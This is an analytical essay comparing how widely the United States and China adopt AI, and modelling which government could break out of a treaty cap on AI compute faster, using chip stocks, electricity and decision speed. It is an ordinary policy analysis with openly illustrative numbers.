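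Much of the case for China rests on the popularity of its models, many of which anyone can download and run. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, ranks them by use. In spring 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, led the ranking for two weeks, according to QOSHE's *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026). By mid-September seven of the nine most popular models were Chinese, according to a Foreign Policy article that Minval summarized. The South Korean article *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, from OhmyNews, reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled 35 percent of the text that the top 20 models processed in the week to October 12.

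These rankings show where models come from, not where their users are. Airbnb, an American company, uses a model from China's Alibaba for customer service, which makes the Chinese model more popular but spreads AI through the American economy. Since February 2026, Chinese models have handled more than 30 percent of American companies' traffic every week. The rankings also leave out people who use ChatGPT or a rival through its own app. American models still earn more revenue than Chinese ones.

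Robots are better evidence because they are already in use in Chinese factories. In 2024 China had about 2,027,000 factory robots in operation and the United States about 394,000, according to CSIS. Chinese factories installed another 354,000 in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. But China has about four times as many people, so it has only about a quarter more robots per person. Many of these robots repeat a programmed movement and use little AI, so the number of robots is not yet a measure of AI use. It does show that Chinese manufacturers are willing to automate, which should help AI spread in factories.

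### The AI Plus plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan calls for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and intelligent devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Its goal is for China to become an AI economy and an AI society by 2035.

The Foreign Policy article points out that it isn't clear what the percentages count. The steel that officials had to deliver in the 1958 campaign could at least be weighed, but AI penetration depends on the definition. Suppose a city has a million adults. Of these, 700,000 own a phone with an AI assistant installed, 300,000 have opened the assistant at least once, and 50,000 use it at work every week. The city's penetration could be 70, 30 or 5 percent. On the first definition, it has nearly met the 2027 goal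 and could get the rest of the way as people replace their old phones. Only weekly use at work is much of a guide to productivity.

A vague target can still have an effect in a system that promotes officials for carrying out central policies, because officials learn from it what to favor. China has also set goals that are easier to check. In January 2026 the government announced that by 2027 the country would have 1,000 industrial AI agents, 500 worked-out uses for them and 1,000 model companies to demonstrate the technology. China has hundreds of thousands of industrial companies, so the value of these demonstrations depends on how many other companies copy them.

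The plan mainly aims to use data from factories, delivery networks and cities to train AI models, often small ones built for one job. One company in Guangdong province trained a model on images from smart cameras to check the quality of its products. The model saves the company more than $140,000 a year, according to a commission of the US Congress. That is a modest saving, and AI would raise national productivity only if ordinary companies made many thousands of similar improvements.

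Some American readers see China's focus on applications as a fallback because the country can't get enough chips. American Affairs suggests that Beijing may instead have made a sincere and possibly well-founded judgment about where the benefits of AI will come from. The plan also doesn't explain all of China's success. Garekar (2026), in *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit*, credits both fierce competition between Chinese companies and state subsidies for the country's cheap, efficient models.

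The Foreign Affairs article treats the plan as a handicap. One of the plan's priorities is "global cooperation", and officials who follow it closely may move money from health care, where AI has proved useful, to loosely defined international projects. The article also argues that Beijing's preference for state-owned firms and chosen national champions keeps weak products on the market, which other companies have little reason to adopt. The shift of money away from health care is only a possibility, but Luo and colleagues' finding that central industrial policies fit local conditions less well than local ones makes it plausible. They also found that orders from Beijing overcame officials' reluctance to copy their rivals, which could help AI spread between cities.

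The United States has no comparable national plan, and Rudd takes China's plan as a sign that China has the advantage. But results can fall far short of a government's plan, as they did with China's earlier target of making 70 percent of its core components and materials by 2025.

### DeepSeek in hospitals and government offices

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones, and anyone could download it. Reports soon described its rapid spread through state-owned companies, hospitals and local governments. Such quick adoption by public institutions across a huge country seemed to fit the command view.

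Within months, analysts found that this adoption was shallow, limited and slow, according to the Foreign Affairs article. Most institutions had put the model on bulky "all-in-one" machines that worked separately from their other software. A doctor could type in a question, but the machine could not look up a patient's test results or add to their file. Any count of installations would include a hospital that bought one, but its work went on much as before, as it did in early factories that bought an electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts.

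Smaller Chinese hospitals often could not have gone further because they lacked information systems that could collect the data an AI model needs. Many, especially in the countryside, still kept patients' records on paper, and electronic records were often incomplete and followed different standards. In the United States, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals could add AI to systems they already had, for example to suggest treatments, predict health risks and simplify billing.

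In January 2026, foreign observers saw the arrival of OpenClaw, a free AI agent, as more proof that China was ahead in using AI. Hobbyists and independent developers enjoyed experimenting with it, but security flaws and disappointing performance soon limited its spread. Small firms usually want a reliable product that somebody else maintains, and many get one through cloud computing, which means renting computers and software over the internet. A company that already rents its sales software can receive an AI feature as an update, while one that keeps customer records in a spreadsheet has to build something first. American companies use cloud services more than twice as much as Chinese companies do, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large as China's.

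The wave of installations also resembles Soviet computing, where factories received machines they had little reason to use. An official can easily report that the city hospital has installed DeepSeek, but a superior has to ask the doctors to find out whether they rely on it. The resemblance has limits, because shallow use is common when a technology is new, whoever governs the country. Many companies outside China are also stuck at an early stage. The Scaffold, a newsletter, cites surveys in which 88 percent of organizations say they use AI somewhere, but only 8.6 percent of companies have AI agents in regular operation.

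### Ding's diffusion deficit

The Foreign Affairs article follows an argument Ding made three years earlier. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that China, like the Soviet Union before it, had a "diffusion deficit" and was much better at inventing technology than at spreading it.

To measure the deficit, he divided the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into two groups. One measures the capacity to innovate, for example the quality of a country's three best universities and the research spending of its three top firms. The other measures the capacity to diffuse innovations, for example how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

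In the 2020 index, China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. Both countries do better on innovation than on diffusion, but China drops 33 places and the United States drops 15. Comparing them only on innovation would make them seem almost level.

Ding found the same weakness in other data. On an index of access to information and communications technology, China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. He accepted that some technologies, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, had spread very quickly in China, but considered these exceptions.

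He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. China had 29 in 2020–2021 and the United States had 159. The Foreign Affairs article gives figures of 38 and 150 for 2023–2024, so the American lead has shrunk from more than five to one to about four to one. The United States is still ahead even though China awards more doctorates in science and engineering, about 50,000 in 2022 compared with 34,000. But the count is an odd test of diffusion, because publishing at a leading conference is a sign of good research, while Ding's own theory stresses colleges that teach standard methods to large numbers of ordinary engineers.

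Links between universities and companies bear more directly on his theory. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers in the United States published more than twice as many AI papers with both university and company authors as researchers in China did. Even China's state news agency listed weak exchange between universities and companies among the country's main problems in AI talent. One reason, according to the Foreign Affairs article, is that Chinese universities fear losing the rights to their inventions if they work with companies. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave universities patent rights and incentives to bring their inventions to market.

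The case is weaker because much of the evidence is old and some of it no longer holds. In 2023 Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing reports from 2019 and 2020, but China now installs more of them than all other countries combined. He also repeated a judgment he had written with two colleagues, that Chinese language models were years behind. By autumn 2026 the best of them were about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That gap concerns invention rather than adoption, but the mistaken judgment is a reason not to assume that Chinese weaknesses will last.

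The other problem is that richer countries generally rank higher on such indicators, and roughly sixty countries were richer per head than China in 2020. China's average rank of 47 is therefore no worse than its income would predict, and perhaps better. China does spread technology less well than it invents it, but this deficit may mostly mean that it invents unusually well for its income level.

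The Foreign Affairs article relies on much of the same evidence, including the cloud figures, the jointly written papers and the count of universities, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds material on DeepSeek, hospitals and business software.

### People, firms and depth of use

Few measures of AI use cover both countries in the same way. The table below gives the most useful ones, along with two figures that cover only one country. Most of the data come from companies that sell AI, software or advice about them.

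| Measure | China | United States | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | Microsoft (commercial) |
| Organizations using generative AI, July 2024 | 83% | 65% | SAS and Coleman Parkes (commercial) |
| Use of AI at work, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) | McKinsey (commercial) |
| Firms using AI, end of July 2026 | – | 22% | US Census Bureau (official) |
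| Industrial firms using specialized models or AI agents, mid-2025 | Nearly 50% | – | IDC (commercial) |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the American rate | More than 85% | Reported by Ding (independent) |
| Factory robots per million people, 2024 | About 1,400 | About 1,200 | Calculated from CSIS (independent) |

Microsoft estimates that a clearly larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, although China has more users in total, about 150 million compared with 58 million. It estimates the shares largely from data its own software collects, then adjusts for differences between countries in devices and internet access. Chinese people mostly use Chinese AI apps on their phones, so the estimate for China is probably less reliable than the one for the United States.

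A rough check suggests that Microsoft's estimate for China was too low or quickly went out of date. By autumn 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance's chatbot alone had about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. That would be about 39 percent of China's working-age population if all the users were of working age and lived in China. ByteDance has reason to count generously, and it may include anyone who opened the app once in a month. Even so, the American lead in the share of people using AI may have disappeared since Microsoft measured it.

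The surveys of companies contradict each other even more. SAS, an American software company, found Chinese organizations well ahead in using generative AI, but American ones slightly ahead in having fully implemented it. McKinsey found no real difference. In its figures for Greater China, which normally includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, 25 percent used AI regularly only for work and 31 percent used it both at work and privately, for a total of 56 percent. The American figures were 15 and 42 percent, for a total of 57 percent. Because the parts add up exactly to the totals, the totals seem to describe the people who answered the survey, not whole companies. Both regions had also started from similar levels, 19 percent in Greater China and 16 percent in North America, so neither was clearly moving faster.

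The US Census Bureau's figure of 22 percent looks low beside these because the bureau asks a large sample of employers, most of them small, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Commercial surveys tend to reach managers at larger companies, who use AI more. The bureau's 22 percent and the 88 percent that The Scaffold reports could both be accurate.

Comparing the Census figure with a Chinese commercial survey would therefore give China an enormous and mostly imaginary lead. IDC's estimate, for example, covers only industrial firms. The Chinese company Baidu, which sells AI services, claims that 81 percent of Chinese firms already use AI agents in core production and management, according to OhmyNews. Compared with the 8.6 percent in The Scaffold's surveys, that would put Chinese companies almost ten times ahead, but the gap more likely reflects a looser definition of "agent." An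 official Chinese survey would need the same caution as other statistics from authoritarian governments, particularly if officials' careers depended on meeting the AI Plus targets.

The American lead looks strongest in depth of use, because the cloud services and business software that bring AI into daily work are much more widespread in the United States. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies charge little and most give their best models away, so revenue understates Chinese use, but the gap suggests that Chinese customers are not yet willing to pay much for AI.

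Some Chinese use of AI is now deep, or at least heavy, judging by the amount of text that models process. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. ByteDance's Doubao models processed 63 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion a day in June 2026. Divided among 380 million users, the June figure would be about 470,000 tokens per person per day, or roughly four novels. People don't chat that much, so most of the volume must come from software that calls the models automatically, in ByteDance's own apps or at other companies. The shallow DeepSeek installations of 2025 may therefore not be a good guide to 2026.

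Heavy use needs chips, though, and the United States has an estimated seven times China's AI computing power, according to The Freedom Frequency, or 16 times, according to 80,000 Hours. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies are now increasing their spending faster. Tencent's investment in the second quarter of 2026 was 176 percent higher than a year before. Unless the supply of chips also grows, some of that money may only raise chip prices.

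### Income, infrastructure and attitudes

The United States is a democracy, but it is also much richer than China. Microsoft estimates that Americans are 1.7 times as likely as Chinese people to use AI. The American lead over the Soviet Union in computers in 1970 was much larger, although the income gap was no larger then. Income alone could not explain that lead. Income should matter less for AI, because chatbots are free or cheap, while a computer in 1970 was a major investment. Even so, one-party rule has not kept China from spreading AI widely.

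Digital infrastructure is harder to separate from the political and economic system. A village clinic keeps paper records mainly because it is poor, and a clinic in an equally poor democracy would have the same trouble using DeepSeek. But American companies buy ten times as much business software as Chinese companies, and income can't fully explain that gap because the American economy is far less than ten times as large. China's weak protection of inventions and its favoring of state-owned firms probably contribute. An elected government could also run its economy this way.

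In a Stanford survey that Dan Wang cites in The Freedom Frequency, 84 percent of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. *Whose AI Will Rule The World?* (Dreyer, 2026) also finds the Chinese more hopeful. If optimism encourages people to use AI, China's lower share of users in Microsoft's data is harder to explain by attitudes.

Attitudes toward AI may also depend partly on the regime. Wang notes that American laboratories have frightened the public with talk of mass unemployment and human extinction, which the Chinese state has avoided. A government that controls the media can avoid such talk more easily than an elected one. But people may also hesitate to tell a survey that they dislike a technology their government promotes. If censorship raises optimism and optimism raises use, a study that holds attitudes constant would miss part of the regime's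 effect.

The best evidence on regime type comes from outside China and the United States. In Microsoft's report of January 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of working-age people using AI, at 64 percent, followed by Singapore at 60.9 percent. The United States ranked 24th at 28.3 percent, according to The Scaffold. The Emirates are an authoritarian federation of monarchies, and Singapore is authoritarian by most accounts, though not all. Neither has a model that competes with the best American ones. Their people adopted AI built by companies elsewhere, as Norwegians adopted imported electric cars.

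This agrees with Stier's finding that monarchies were ahead of democracies in spreading the internet. But Ireland, Spain and Belgium, all democracies, also ranked above the United States. The American ranking shows that a rich democracy with the best models can still be slow to use them. The two leaders are small, rich and well connected, and their governments have promoted AI energetically without taking over the firms that use it. Their success is evidence that AI can spread widely without elections, but it offers little support for a command economy, since both countries rely largely on prices and private firms.

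These figures describe the first few years of a technology that may take much longer to change an economy. In an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said the winner would emerge from a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. By that standard, the share of people who have tried a chatbot matters less than whether hospitals, factories and small firms reorganize their work around AI. The United States starts from a better position to do that, but China has been catching up faster than Ding expected in 2023.

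## Which view better predicts the speed of an AI breakout?

Breaking a compute cap meets most of the conditions that favor central command, but the chips and skilled people it requires come mostly from the economy the state already has. Which view predicts better therefore depends on how much computation the forbidden system needs. If it needs a great deal, the country with more chips will finish first even if its government is slow to decide, but if it needs little, the country whose government decides faster will finish first.

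### The parts of breakout time

A short formula splits breakout time into parts:

*T* = *D* + *W* / (*q* × *S* × *e*)

*T* is the breakout time in months. *D* is the delay before the project runs at full scale, including the time to decide, issue permits, merge rival laboratories and bring the chips under one command. *W* is the amount of computation the forbidden system needs. *S* is the national stock of AI chips, *q* is the share of that stock the state can use for the project, and *e* is the efficiency of the state's algorithms relative to its rival's. A state with an *e* of 0.5 needs twice as much computation as its rival to get the same result.

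In the command view, a ruler who can ignore courts and shareholders should decide sooner (*D*) and take more chips away from customers (*q*). The diffusion view is mainly about the number of chips a country has (*S*) and the quality of its algorithms (*e*). A country has many chips because many firms found uses for AI and paid for data centers, and it has good algorithms because many laboratories competed and copied each other. Skilled people raise *e*, and a shortage of them lengthens *D*. Neither view covers *W*, which depends on the technology.

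### An example with invented numbers

Let China's whole stock of chips equal 1. Dan Wang estimates in The Freedom Frequency that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute, so the American stock is 7. The other numbers are invented. Suppose the American government can pool half of its country's chips and the Chinese government nine-tenths, their algorithms are equally good (*e* = 1), and the system needs 14 months of work from all of China's chips (*W* = 14).

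The American run then lasts 14 / (0.5 × 7) = 4 months, and the Chinese run lasts 14 / 0.9 = 15.6 months. China finishes first only if its government starts more than 11 months before the American one. If the system needs a tenth as much computation, the runs last 0.4 and 1.6 months, and a head start of five weeks is enough.

The table repeats the calculation with larger Chinese stocks.

| China's chips (US = 7) | Compute needed (*W*) | American run (months) | Chinese run (months) | Head start China needs |
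|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 months |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5 weeks |
| 3.5 | 14 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2 weeks |
| 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | About a day |
| 7 | 14 | 4.0 | 2.2 | None |

A government's power to command chips matters most when the two countries have nearly equal stocks or the forbidden system takes little compute. With these values of *q*, China's run is as fast as the American one once China has about 56 percent as many chips. If the United States has seven times as many chips as China, though, its government would have to pool only 13 percent of them to match a China that pooled 90 percent of its own.

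The formula assumes that the stocks stay the same size during the run. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, reports in *AI chips* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If both stocks grew that fast and both projects took their usual share of the new chips, the runs for a *W* of 14 would last 3.5 and 10.2 months. Growth helps the country with the longer run, and China would need a head start of less than seven months. But if other governments responded to a Chinese breakout by cutting off its supply of foreign chips, China would lose most of that growth.

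The formula also assumes that twice as many chips do the work in half the time. That is roughly true of one training run but probably not of research, where each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. Gan assumes that a project has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. The American project, with 3.9 times as much compute, would then be only about twice as fast. If it took four months, the Chinese project would take about eight. Gan chose this value for illustration, but it seems right that research speeds up by less than compute grows, and this makes a quick start more valuable.

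### National shares of compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is close to Wang's ratio of seven to one. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

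Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. A column in Mint gave the United States 75 percent of global AI computing power and China 15 percent, or five to one, while 80,000 Hours put the ratio at 16 to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead of location and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total, but the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

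Location is probably the better measure for a breakout, because Beijing can take over a data center in Guizhou but not one that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The choice of measure makes little difference for an expensive system, however. With a *W* of 14, China would need a head start of 10 months at a ratio of five to one and nearly 14 months at 16 to one.

China is unlikely to approach parity in AI compute by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's.

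Imports could narrow the gap faster. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) recounts. But in May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market, according to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an opinion piece by the investor Heffernan. The American lead in chips comes from firms that expected to profit from AI, as the diffusion view would predict, and from export controls, which have nothing to do with how either country runs its economy.

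### How many chips could each state pool?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Each of the largest owners has more than all Chinese companies combined, not counting smuggled chips. An American project might therefore not need to pool chips from several companies if one of the largest owners were willing to take part.

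Many of those chips are already in use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. A government that took half of the country's chips would cut off firms and hospitals that rely on AI, and they would object. Diffusion therefore gives a country more chips for a breakout, but it also gives more people a reason to resist when the state takes those chips.

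The nine-tenths assumed for China is generous. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large data center in Inner Mongolia that holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site. It is also about 4 percent of China's total, if China has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, as Epoch's smuggling estimate implies. Local governments and investors have also spread many chips across small sites.

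A national project in China would also have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Owners of smuggled chips may have hidden them from Chinese as well as American officials. If China could pool only half of its chips, its run in the example would last 28 months instead of 15.6.

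Beijing could raise its share, *q*, without buying more chips by linking its largest sites and standardizing their software before the breakout. But this would take months or years, and foreign governments might notice.

### One training run or a research program?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic developers use for training. The table shows how long runs at the limit, 100 times the limit and 1,000 times the limit would take, assuming each chip runs at a third of that speed.

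| Chips | H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1 month |
| 90% of China's stock | 1.8 million | 28 minutes | 2 days | 19 days |
| Half of the American stock | 7 million | 7 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days |

The rows for the national stocks understate the time needed, because a run spread over distant sites would lose time sending data between them. Even so, a single large data center could pass the treaty's limit within a day. At 1,000 times the limit, the American run finishes only two weeks before the Chinese one. If the forbidden system were a larger version of a familiar kind of model, the outcome would depend almost entirely on how quickly each state decided to build it, and the command view would be right.

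A *W* of 14 stands for about 2.5 × 10^28 operations, or some 25,000 times the limit. A state might need that much if nobody knew how to build the system, because it would have to run many experiments and discard most of the results before it knew what to train. Nobody knows which case applies. Scher and colleagues write that no one can say what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so they set their limit low.

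*W* is probably smaller for a state that goes second, as the Soviet bomb suggests. With AI, spies could steal the finished model, so their state would not need a training run. A state with strong intelligence services might prefer that route, whether it is authoritarian or democratic.

*W* also falls as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a system with a *W* of 14 will have a *W* of 1.4 about two years later. China would need a head start of 11.6 months at the beginning of that period and only five weeks at the end. If the draft treaty's limits on research fail, conditions that favored the country with more chips when the agreement began would gradually shift toward favoring the country that decides faster.

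### The lag of Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for models that anyone can download, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

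These estimates probably understate the American lead because they compare released models. The economics blog Noahpinion points out that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in January 2026 and used it internally from February, but released a version only in April because it worried about the model's hacking skills. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that, by Z.ai's own figures, was slightly better than Mythos at finding software flaws but well behind at turning them into working attacks. That release came about seven months after Anthropic finished training Mythos.

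Estimating *e* is harder. If the whole seven-month average lag came from worse algorithms, and algorithms improved at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, Chinese *e* would be about 0.53. In the example with a *W* of 14, the Chinese run would then last 29 months. But part of the lag comes from having fewer chips, which the formula already counts in *S*, so China's *e* is probably between 0.53 and 1. It could even be higher than 1, since a shortage of chips pushes laboratories to use them efficiently.

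Chinese laboratories also keep up partly by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This helps a follower approach the frontier but not pass it, because there it has no stronger model to learn from. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind and breaks a 36-month pause on its first day reaches the leader's frozen level after 12 months. Once it is ahead, it has only its own research, which runs at about an eighth of the leader's pace. Even if the leader waits until the pause ends to restart, the leader still reaches the final goal first, in month 39.6. These figures depend on chosen inputs, but the reasoning applies to any follower that relies on copying.

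The supply of researchers gives neither country a clear advantage. Wang thinks China has more of them, but American laboratories attract many of the best, including Chinese ones, with higher pay and better access to chips. Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration could undo this by pushing Chinese researchers out of the United States.

### AI doing AI research

The formula treats research as work that people do with the help of chips, but AI systems are taking over part of it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar time budget improved it by 23 percent. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates from a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by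 2032. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, though they benefit if investors believe this.

The effect on the pace of progress is still unclear. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models improved faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch's independent tests showed no general speedup as of August 2026.

If AI does most of the research, a country with many chips can make up for a shortage of researchers, and China's large number of engineers would matter less than it did for the bomb. That favors the United States, which has more chips and better models to run on them. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the number of AI agents available for research may grow faster than one would estimate from chip counts.

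But automation could also shorten the research itself. If agents could find the method for the forbidden system within a few weeks, *W* would be small and the speed of the decision would matter most again. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is partly meant to prevent this by stopping progress before AI can automate AI research.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States has added about 200, according to The Freedom Frequency. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, published in The Straits Times, reports that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts by 2030. In advanced economies, a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. American voters are also resisting data centers.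 Wang notes that candidates who campaigned against data centers won Senate seats or governorships in the 2026 midterm elections in states including Texas and Ohio.

Extra electricity counts for less in a breakout than in a long competition, because the chips a state already runs have power, and more electricity can't speed up a project that is waiting for chips. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At that rate, all of China's AI chips would need a little over 4 gigawatts, about 0.2 percent of the capacity it has added since 2020. Heffernan estimates that the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-center capacity by the end of 2026.

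China's spare power would help if the country could get more chips, because it could plug them in as fast as they arrived, while American companies might have to leave some of theirs idle. Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be short of about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028, according to Heffernan. Spare power would also make it easier to gather scattered chips in one place and so raise *q*. The command view is therefore right about China's ability to build power stations, but that ability would shorten a breakout only if the shortage of chips eased.

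### How quickly could each government decide?

No government has yet tried to take over its country's AI industry, so the evidence on *D* is indirect.

China's leaders face few legal obstacles. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, and the party can pressure companies without using a law. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma gave a speech criticizing China's financial regulators. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to start, the authorities halted the initial public offering of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history.

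But stopping a company is easier than getting several companies to build something together, and Beijing has had more trouble with chips. Heffernan cites a Reuters report, based on two sources, that regulators have told new data centers receiving any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Yet Wang describes Chinese laboratories as still scrambling to rent or smuggle the foreign chips they need. The leaders can issue an order in days, but companies hurt by it look for ways around it. The bomb project moved slowly too. Seven years passed between the decision to build the bomb and the creation of the commission that could command the ministries.

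American presidents also have emergency powers. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defense and require companies to fill defense orders first. Courts would probably have to decide whether the act covers taking over much of the country's AI compute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, claiming broad presidential power. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

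The US government has so far preferred to bargain with AI companies. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and leading technology firms had signed a White House accord under which the companies would police themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, did not. Because the accord is about safety, it is weak evidence of what a president would do in an emergency, but it does suggest that the government has no routine way to direct the industry. The Institute for Progress says American policymakers are poorly equipped to measure and forecast AI progress, and recommends clearer roles for the agencies involved.

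However, an American breakout might not need a takeover. The companies that would build the forbidden system already have the staff and chips, and several of them explicitly aim to fully automate AI research. The government could withdraw from the treaty and let them resume. The delay might then be short, as the diffusion view would predict, because private firms would have done the preparation. China has similar laboratories, but each has far fewer chips, so China has more need to merge them.

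Truman's eight weeks give a rough idea of how much time command might save. Suppose Beijing could start two months sooner than Washington. With the shares and stocks in the example, China would finish first if the system needed a *W* below about 2.4, or roughly 4 × 10^27 operations. That is about 4,000 times the treaty's limit, so China would finish first on many systems that the treaty forbids. Above that level, the United States would finish first because of its lead in chips.

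### A treaty that equalizes the stocks

The seven-to-one ratio describes a world without a treaty. Arms control agreements often set equal ceilings, as New START did when it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If an AI treaty gave both countries the same number of chips, the diffusion view would lose its strongest point. With 7 units each and a *W* of 14, a Chinese run using nine-tenths of the country's chips would take 2.2 months, and an American run using half would take 4 months.

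Gan reaches a similar result by another method. In his main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring the follower with equal compute would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, an agreement between rivals with equal compute couldn't begin, but it could if monitoring cost half as much.

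The details of the treaty could remove part of China's advantage too. Scher and colleagues would have both countries move their chips into monitored facilities, which would do much of the pooling in advance for both governments. If both could then use nine-tenths of their chips, both runs would take 2.2 months, and only the speed of the decision would differ. The two countries' chip stocks also might not be equal, since the draft doesn't require it and Washington would have little reason to give up its lead.

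A treaty could instead make *D* matter less by cutting both countries' chip stocks. If each country destroyed half its chips, starting from the original seven-to-one position, the runs for a *W* of 14 would last 8 and 31 months. China would need a head start of 23 months instead of 11.6, and both governments would have more time to notice a breakout.

### A hidden start

A closed state may be able to hide the beginning of a breakout, leaving other governments less time to respond than *T* suggests. Suppose China's run takes 15.6 months and it hides the first ten. The United States would have 5.6 months left and would need four for its own run, leaving 1.6 months to confirm the evidence, decide and restart. If those steps took three months, the United States would lose despite having seven times as many chips. The speed of decisions therefore matters for the responding country as well as for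 the one that breaks out.

In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep a 36-month agreement until month 18.9 if they can restart development as soon as they detect a breach. That incentive ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. It ends early because chips accumulate during the pause, so a follower that breaks out after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, faster than Epoch's nine-month doubling time for new chips, so the real catch-up time would probably shrink more slowly.

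In the same example, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time to make cheating unattractive. But a government that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. A treaty designed for rational governments could therefore fail badly against a reckless one.

Hiding a large project is difficult, though. In an interview about a proposed pause between the United States and China, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. According to the proposal, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

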